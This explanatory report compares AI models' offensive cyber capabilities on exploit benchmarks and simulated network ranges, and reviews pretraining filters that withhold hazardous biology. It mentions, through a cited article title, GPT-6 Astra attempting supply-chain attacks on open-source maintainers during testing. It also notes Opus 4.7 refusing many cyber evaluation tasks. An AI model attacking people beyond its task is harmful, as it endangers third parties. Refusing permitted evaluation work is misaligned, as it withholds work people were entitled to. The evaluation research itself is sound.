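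The distinction between finding flaws and building exploits affects which developer counts as the leader. If a government had set its threshold at finding serious flaws, models from several developers might have crossed it before April 2026, but probably only Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold set at reliably building exploits against a modern browser.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The best comparison between developers at the same general level is among GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified. On ExploitGym, however, GPT-5.4 built 54 exploits, Opus 4.6 built 15 and Gemini built 12. If general coding ability determined skill at building exploits, these numbers should have been much closer.

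Persistence may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.4 averaged 444 model calls per task, against 286 for Opus 4.6 and 175 for Gemini. Wang and colleagues also ran each model with its own company's coding tool, so the comparison covers tools as well as models. Models trained to keep working on hard coding problems would do better here even if they were never trained on exploits.

On ExploitBench, which gives every model the same basic tools, Gemini gained partial control of V8 on 16 flaws, three more than GPT-5.5. When Lee and Brumley added prompts that encouraged a stalled model to continue, GPT-5.5's total rose to 22 and Gemini's fell to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of Gemini's attempts early. Which model did better at this stage therefore depended on whether the models were prompted to continue. Neither could reliably get beyond partial control.

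The published comparisons for ExploitBench and ExploitGym include no models from Meta or xAI. On CyScenarioBench, Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, and Google also reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models are older than Anthropic's Mythos 5, which scored 36.7% in June. The zeros could reflect a general lag of a few months rather than neglect of cybersecurity, because a model that completes 30 steps of an attack and fails at the last one scores the same as a model that cannot begin.

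### GPT-6 Astra in September

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. However, the test supplies the patch for each flaw, and OpenAI pooled five attempts, as Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that a model saw the test's flaws, or publicly available attacks on them, during training.

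OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports a score of 39.0% for Astra on this version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 11.5%, according to the security company Penligent, which reproduced OpenAI's results.

The drop should not be attributed entirely to memorised answers. Security experts knew or strongly suspected that the original 41 flaws allowed a complete exploit, but OpenAI describes the new ones only as high-severity, so some of them may not allow one. Memory also can't explain everything Astra did on the new version, because it discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an attack. The new version separates the two models more clearly. Astra's score on it was more than three times Sol's, whereas on the old test Astra had reached the ceiling.

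Irregular found similar gains on real products. Its FrontierCyber test gives a model a goal and current software or hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

On a set of shorter tasks, success at evasion barely changed between Sol and Astra (51% to 52%), while success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Skills within cybersecurity therefore advance at different speeds, and a single score for the domain can hide one that has stalled.

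Astra's ability against well-defended targets was less clear in September. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. Irregular, however, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any challenge in Irregular's top difficulty class. The findings may differ because the targets were different or because OpenAI and Irregular defined "hardened" differently.

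### The Zero Energy result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both models succeeded in every run that finished on a better-defended network, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI launched in November, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

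The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This makes it less likely that they succeeded by repeating attacks from their training data.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same results. The range was also misconfigured, so the perfect record may overstate what the models could do against the defences AISI intended.

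Zero Energy can't be used to rank developers, because AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on it. Anthropic's or Google's newest models might also complete every run, or they might complete none.

### Where the skill came from

Anthropic said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber skills, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. These claims differ because a company can include many security problems among its ordinary coding tasks without aiming to improve cyber skills.

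The model's general results fit Anthropic's explanation, since a larger and generally better model would be expected to hack better as well. In its safety report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, including a 16.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Mythos Preview was also above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds some private benchmarks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes this partly to the model being larger than its predecessors.

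But this is only a correlation, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data. The explanation also fits poorly with Anthropic's later statement that Opus 5 was weak at exploits, as intended, because it wasn't trained on offensive tasks. If general gains were enough to produce Mythos Preview's exploits, leaving out those tasks should have made less difference.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber directly for security work, but has not said it did the same for Astra. Astra's launch announcement attributes the model to advances in OpenAI's pretraining, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and alignment, without singling out security. *Path to Astra* describes training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, but not how it learned to carry them out.

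The change of leader should therefore not be explained as a company that trains for hacking overtaking one that doesn't. GPT-6 Cyber shows that OpenAI considers direct training worthwhile, but it is not known how much of Astra's own skill came from such training.

### General standing and the length of each lead

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview led in cybersecurity and was also far ahead in general coding. It scored 93% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 80% for the best models at the start of the year. Its lead in cybersecurity may have been larger than its general capability predicted. GPT-5.4's advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro in exploits is better evidence that something specific to a developer affects exploit performance, because the two models had about the same coding score.

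Astra's case is more striking, at least on the Artificial Analysis index, where it scored below both Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and only 0.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra more than doubled Sol's success rate on CyScenarioBench. If the index measured general capability well, almost all of that improvement would be a domain residual.

That reading is probably too strong. Besides Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems, OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and claimed the lead in software engineering and computer use. The index rose by only 0.3 points in a generation with these gains, so it probably misses some general progress, perhaps in the long, persistent work that CyScenarioBench also requires. Astra's cyber lead was larger than expected from its place on that index, but it is unclear how much of the lead was specific to cybersecurity.

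Anthropic's lead lasted three to five months, depending on the test. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could both nearly complete The Last Ones. That cyber range was by then too easy to separate them. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% and Sol 27%, and Anthropic kept its lead until Astra scored 59% in September. Anthropic had said a rival would need at least six months to release something similar, which is longer than even the five-month estimate.

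The length of OpenAI's lead is still unknown. At launch, Astra was 12 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. AISI expects to test other companies' models, but until it runs them on the Zero Energy range, results from that range can't show whether anyone has caught up.

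## Leaving a domain out of training: Claude Opus 5 and filtered biology models

Researchers can test whether capabilities share a cause by leaving one domain out of training, improving the model in every other way, and seeing whether the omitted skill improves too. Anthropic has done something like this with cybersecurity in several Claude models. Other researchers have done it with biology, in small language models and in a model of DNA.

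Ideally, a developer would measure the effect of leaving out a domain by training two models that differ only in that omission. Some of the biology studies did this. Anthropic has published no such pair, so anyone judging the effect has to compare Claude models that differ in several ways.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after it announced Project Glasswing. At launch, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning to lower them without lowering its other capabilities. It did not explain how it did this or how hard it tried.

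Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives the results from Anthropic's safety report. In the Firefox 147 test, a model receives a set of crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to try to turn one into a working attack, with some of the browser's defences removed.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
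| Firefox 147: full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, and it was almost exactly on the trend line of Anthropic's version of the ECI. If cyber skill followed general capability, its cyber scores should have risen too. Its scores on two of the three tests barely changed, as would be expected if the effort had worked.

But Cybench scores were already close to the maximum, and partial successes on Firefox doubled. Anthropic also published no scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort, so the flat results could have another cause. At most, the effort stopped some cyber skills from improving, and there is no sign that it made the model much worse than its predecessor at anything.

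### General scores of Claude Opus 5

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Anthropic said it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. This is a milder step than removing the subject altogether, because it affects only the practice tasks the developer chooses. The model's pretraining data still came from the public internet, which includes a lot of writing about software flaws.

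The natural comparison is with Mythos 5, released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, for most of the general comparisons. All figures below are percentages except the GDPval-AA ratings.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80 |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 59.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
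| FrontierCode (changes to real projects) | 46.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| FrontierBench (technical work on a command line) | 21.1 | 43.3 | 33.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 49.8 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 84.3 | 90.8 | 87.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 55.7 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 17.0 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 1593 | 1861 | 1747 |

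Across the 13 general results that the card gives for both Opus 5 and Fable 5, Opus 5 leads on nine and trails by less than one point on the other four. Some of those leads probably overstate the difference between the models. When Anthropic ran FrontierBench itself, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 26% of its attempts and handed requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The same happened in 4% of Opus 5's attempts. The interruptions could explain Opus 5's entire ten-point lead on that test.

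The results are similar on Anthropic's version of the ECI, where Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). The scores used different sets of benchmarks, 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that Opus 5 was less capable in general. Leaving out cyber tasks therefore did not visibly reduce performance in coding, research or office work.

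### Cyber scores of Claude Opus 5

Cybersecurity was different. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the tests below, so refusals and blocks shouldn't explain the gaps. In Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test, the model searches real open-source programs for a flaw without hints, then tries to exploit it. The last column shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8's result towards Mythos 5's.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
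|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: average progress | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

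The CyScenarioBench figures come from nine of the benchmark's challenges, so they are not comparable with other testers' published scores. The card shows ExploitGym results only as a chart, so the table omits them.

Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws rests mostly on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic also cites the Firefox test, but the model starts that test with the crashes already provided, so a partial success there is better understood as the beginning of an exploit. On OSS-Fuzz, both models succeeded on about 80% of targets. This may be close to the most any model could achieve within the test's limits, in which case the models could differ more than their scores suggest.

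The evidence on exploits is also uneven. The OSS-Fuzz result, four complete exploits against 13, is a small sample. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that large about 5% of the time. ExploitBench is larger, with 410 attempts per model. Opus 5 finished 24% of its exploits there and Mythos 5 finished 32%, a gap that is real but not very large.

The clearest result is from Firefox. Mythos 5 finished 98% of the attempts in which it got at least partway, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 could usually start an exploit but often failed to complete it.

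Opus 5's weakness seems at least partly specific to exploits. A modest difference in reliability at each step could produce such a gap, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but if Opus 5 were generally less reliable over many steps, it should also have fallen behind on long coding tasks. On ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild entire programs, it scored 93% after five rounds, the same as Mythos 5.

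The difference is much smaller on AISI's cyber ranges. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, a rate comparable to those of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On Doing Life, a newer range with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

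AISI builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who notices these weaknesses and combines them in the right order needs few new exploits, so the work resembles other long computer tasks. This could be why Opus 5 did so well without cyber training. However, Opus 5 was well behind on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations. That result doesn't fit the explanation, but nine challenges are too few to be conclusive.

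### Improvement without cyber training

Opus 4.8 is also a useful comparison, alongside Mythos 5, because Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. With that policy unchanged, Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on every cyber test. Complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from two to 99, and full exploits on Firefox rose from 8.8% to 52.4%.

Anthropic says its smaller Sonnet 5 also had no targeted cyber training. It completed no exploits on ExploitBench and scored 3.3% on CyScenarioBench. Among these three models, cyber skill follows general capability. Sonnet 5 was slightly behind Opus 4.8 and far behind Opus 5 on Anthropic's run of FrontierBench, and the models ranked in the same order on the cyber tests.

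The improvement was also fast. Opus 4.7 built a full Firefox exploit in 1.2% of attempts in April, and Opus 5 did so in 52.4% in July. Mythos Preview had scored 72% in April. If Anthropic ran the test the same way each time, Opus 5 closed most of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in three months, even though Anthropic had deliberately not trained it on cyber tasks.

A developer's promise not to train on hacking tasks would therefore not keep its models below a regulator's fixed threshold for long. Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold of 50% on the Firefox test in April, but Opus 4.7 would not have. Opus 5 would have crossed it by July.

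### Other explanations for the gap

Opus 5 may have fallen behind Mythos 5 on exploits because it is a smaller model rather than because of the omitted training. Anthropic does not disclose the size of either model, but it sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller and cheaper to run. A larger model may retain more of the obscure details about browsers and processors, which matter more for exploits than for ordinary programming.

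It is also unclear what training Mythos 5 received that Opus 5 did not. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for cyber skills either, and reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks. Anthropic may have trained the Mythos models on ordinary coding problems that happened to involve security, and removed such problems from Opus 5's training. Without knowing how their training differed, outsiders can't tell whether Opus 5 was unusually weak at cyber tasks for its general capability or Mythos 5 was unusually strong.

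Biology is a useful comparison because Anthropic did not announce any similar omission there. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, ahead of Mythos 5 (0.56) and Opus 4.8 (0.47). It also matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most measures of designing genetic sequences and predicting their properties. Opus 5 equals Mythos 5 in biology and general work but not in exploits, which suggests that something is missing from its cyber training.

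Results from a longer biology task weaken that conclusion. Anthropic asked models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run, giving up on part of the goal, and none in another. Anthropic found that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. The same habit could make an exploit attempt fail even without a gap in cyber training. Three runs are weak evidence, but Opus 5 did fall behind on a long, open-ended task in a domain that Anthropic had not said it left out of training.

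### Claude Opus 5.5

The gap lasted about two months. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it reported that the model was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost every cyber test. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company reported.

*Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security article, reports CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July, so Anthropic probably changed the tasks or the settings. Only the order of the three models is informative here.

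The summary of the Opus 5 card includes a statement that Anthropic avoided cyber training, but the summary of the Opus 5.5 card does not. Either Anthropic kept the policy and general progress was enough for Opus 5.5 to close the gap with Anthropic's best cyber model, or Anthropic dropped the policy, which would show that a developer can undo this kind of restraint within a single model generation.

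The second explanation seems somewhat more likely. Opus 5 was about as capable as Fable 5 in general, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. The two product lines therefore stayed about level in general capability, while their relative cyber capability changed. A new approach to cyber training would explain that change, but so would better persistence on long tasks.

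Opus 5.5 also makes model size a less convincing explanation for the earlier gap. It caught up with Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic charges 20% less for it than for Opus 5, which doesn't suggest a much larger model. But price is only a rough guide to size, because developers also find cheaper ways to run their models.

Anthropic now redirects requests for many sensitive cyber tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, as 三村 notes, so the public gets less cyber help than the test scores imply. By September, Anthropic had also extended to its mid-priced model the cyber limits that it had previously kept for its best models. It released Sonnet 5.5 with these limits a week after Opus 5.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*. Sonnet 5 had needed only the looser limits of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

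### Pretraining without hazardous biology

In biology, researchers have tried a more drastic omission by removing hazardous text before pretraining begins. The main study is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and others on versions of the data with text related to biological threats removed.

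The filter used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might be hazardous, and in some versions a small language model then selected which of them to remove. This second stage kept many harmless documents that used the same terms. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used in training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They excluded questions that a model could answer through shortcuts, such as clues in the wording of the options. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the unfiltered model scored well above it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

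This is much stronger evidence of causation than anything about Opus 5. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the missing text is by far the most likely reason for the missing knowledge. The result is also evidence against the idea that general progress automatically brings every hazardous capability, at least for capabilities that depend on facts a model must read to know.

The main limitation is the small size of the models tested. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is far less capable than Opus 5, and even the unfiltered version would have been of little use to someone planning an attack. A frontier model might work out some missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data, which a small model couldn't do.

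The filtered models could also use hazardous information when the researchers gave it to them. Current models often work with search tools, and removing a fact from a model's memory offers less protection if the model can look it up and understand it. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of whether a model could guide someone through a failed experiment.

### Filtering by developers

Developers have tested similar filters with less dramatic results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and then pretrained models on what was left. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

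(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on harmless subjects, including coding, did not noticeably fall. The effect was far smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different tests. A company can also choose a cautious filter to keep more useful science, because a filter that removes more hazardous text will usually remove more harmless text too.

OpenAI removed some hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, using a filter first built for GPT-4o. It did not publish results for an otherwise identical unfiltered model, so the size of the filter's effect is unknown.

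Later work addressed the worry that filtering might fail in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents removed as much medical ability while reducing ability in other subjects less. Filtering also had a greater effect in larger models. The largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. That model was still tiny by frontier standards, so the trend is encouraging but may not continue.

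Any filter will miss some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, tested a training method that addresses this by steering what a model learns about a chosen subject into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can later delete. In tests on Wikipedia's biology articles, when some articles were mislabeled, the method removed biology knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than filtering. A company could in principle train one model this way and offer it both with and without the subject. However, the experiments used very small models, so it is unknown whether a frontier model's knowledge would separate as neatly.

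### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The largest deliberate omission from training data in biology was for Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life.

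The developers of Evo 2 trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants), but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) that the model predicted the excluded sequences poorly. It was also close to chance at judging how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses, although it judged mutations well in many other organisms.

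Evo 2 became very good at genomes in general, but not at the one dangerous group that its developers left out of training. DNA is unusually easy to filter this way because database entries normally name the organism each genome came from, so the developers could remove whole groups of viruses by name. Books and web pages have no such labels, and a harmless-looking chapter may contain a single hazardous paragraph.

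Further training can partly restore excluded knowledge in both language models and DNA models, though O'Brien and colleagues found filtering harder to undo than safeguards added after pretraining. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't control what others do with them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can decide who trains it further.

### Missing facts and missing skills

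The biology results suggest that a developer can withhold some knowledge from a model while its general capability rises, but the Claude results suggest that withholding practice in hacking only delays the skill. This may be because the two domains depend on different things.

Much hazardous biology consists of particular facts, such as how a certain virus behaves or which method works for it. A model can't deduce most of these facts from first principles, because someone had to discover them in a laboratory. Better reasoning will therefore not fully make up for relevant documents missing from the training data.

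Writing an exploit depends more on skills that ordinary programmers also use. The attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory, test an idea and try again when it fails. A developer can't remove all of these skills from a model without damaging the coding ability it sells. A model can also run its exploit and immediately see whether it worked, whereas a biology experiment may take weeks and requires a laboratory. Even a model with large gaps in its hacking knowledge can therefore learn from its mistakes during an attack.

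O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering may work well for precise knowledge but less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language, that a model can pick up from many kinds of text. General programming skill, though not a tendency of this kind, is just as widely spread through the training data.

The contrast between the two domains is only partial. Hacking also requires facts, including details of particular browsers, and Opus 5 was weakest on tests where such details probably matter. Biology also requires planning and troubleshooting skills, which may improve with general reasoning. A good coding agent may also be able to rebuild a biological tool that its developer left out. For an AI system with internet access, the ability to find and use facts may matter more than having them in memory.

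The methods also differed between biology and cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text before pretraining, while Anthropic avoided certain cybersecurity practice tasks and, as far as is known, left the pretraining data largely as it was. Filtering might work equally well on exploit techniques, and avoiding practice tasks might fail just as quickly in biology. A fairer comparison would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data includes text about exploits, then give both the same general coding training. If the filtered model still learned to build exploits, the skill would come mainly from general programming.

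## Kimi K3 and other open-weight models, whose lag differs by domain

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights within two weeks, so that anyone could download and run it. K3 came close to the best American models on coding tests but was far behind them at building exploits. It could be a case of one hazardous capability lagging behind the rest, depending on how large the exploit gap was and whether the coding tests overstated K3's ability.

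### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 within a week of its launch. They also give figures for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and which had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model until K3. The results below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's lack of complete exploits, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

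| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average progress | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench: ran code of its own | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones: average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: completed | 1 of 10 | – | up to 7 of 10 |

K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, only once, so it can carry out every step, but not dependably. The average step reached is a rough measure of the difference because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

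K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so refusals don't explain K3's scores. But the assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

The gap is also smaller in time than it looks in percentages. Earlier in July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview dates from April, so K3 was at least three months behind. It was probably not much more than five months behind, because it beat GLM-5.2, and CAISI had found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which dates from February. The estimate is rough because GLM-5.2 scored 21%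 in CAISI's earlier run and 24% in the joint assessment. The best American models had improved so quickly since the spring that a lag of a few months could leave K3 more than 40 points behind.

### K3 on coding and biology tests

K3's coding results suggest a much shorter lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes graphics chips run AI programs efficiently. Fable 5 launched 37 days before K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol seven days before. Taken at face value, such scores put K3 about a month or less behind, though scaling01 is sceptical of reading them that way.

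LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes K3's coding scores as level with those of GPT-5.6 and Mythos, but found that K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, then five months old, on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks. These benchmarks cover drug development and the analysis of large molecular datasets.

K3's lag was therefore about the same in biology and exploits but different in coding. LatchBio's benchmarks mostly test useful research skills, so they are only indirect evidence about biological weapons. There is more direct evidence for GLM-5.2, which the safety nonprofit SaferAI found to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. However, Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the cyber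 test on that model.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4-Pro

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also had uneven capabilities. CAISI tested it in November 2025 against several American models, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The first row adds general scores from Epoch AI.

| | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 145.6 | 150.0 | 143.4 | 140.8 |
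| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | 50.5% | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 72.9% |

K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics but trailed it on both cyber tests, partly because Claude models of that period were unusually good at coding and poor at mathematics for their general capability. K2 Thinking also lost to gpt-oss on Cybench but beat it on every other test in the table, including CVE-Bench.

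K2 Thinking also trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 in software engineering. It did best on questions with short answers and worst on tasks that take many steps, so its weakness in cybersecurity may not mean that Moonshot neglected that field in particular.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, looked similarly uneven in April 2026. CAISI found it close to GPT-5.5 on most mathematics and science tests but far behind on hacking puzzles, where it scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. GPT-5.4 mini is a better comparison, because CAISI gave it about the same overall score as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

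| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's overall score | 800 | 749 | 1260 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

DeepSeek's cyber score was what its general capability predicted, so its domain residual was close to zero. It looked uneven beside GPT-5.5 because the mathematics and science tests were nearly saturated, which hid most of the general gap between the models. The hacking and programming tests were less saturated, so the gap was more visible there. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score statistically from a subset of the puzzles, which may have pulled the score towards the predicted value.

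### Comparing lags in months

A lag is the time since closed models first reached an open-weight model's level. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on the ECI, measured in May 2026, and six to seven months on the Cyber-ECI, measured in October. These numbers alone don't establish that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than they are in general.

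Results for individual models make that doubtful. The table below gives lags in months for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The first row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the next two from CAISI's reports, and the last two from AISI.

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2 | 3 |
| US government tests, all domains | 8 | 6 |
| US government tests, cyber | – | 4 |
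| British government tests, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| British government tests, cyber ranges | more than 7 | almost 7 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's general lag is two or eight months, depending on who measures it. In CAISI's tests, the only ones in the table to cover both cybersecurity and general capability with one method, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. Its cyber lag is longer than its general lag if the general figure comes from the Artificial Analysis index instead.

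Estimates of the lag disagree partly because developers can prepare for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. DeepSeek's report put V4-Pro only about two months behind, on benchmarks it chose itself. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included private ones.

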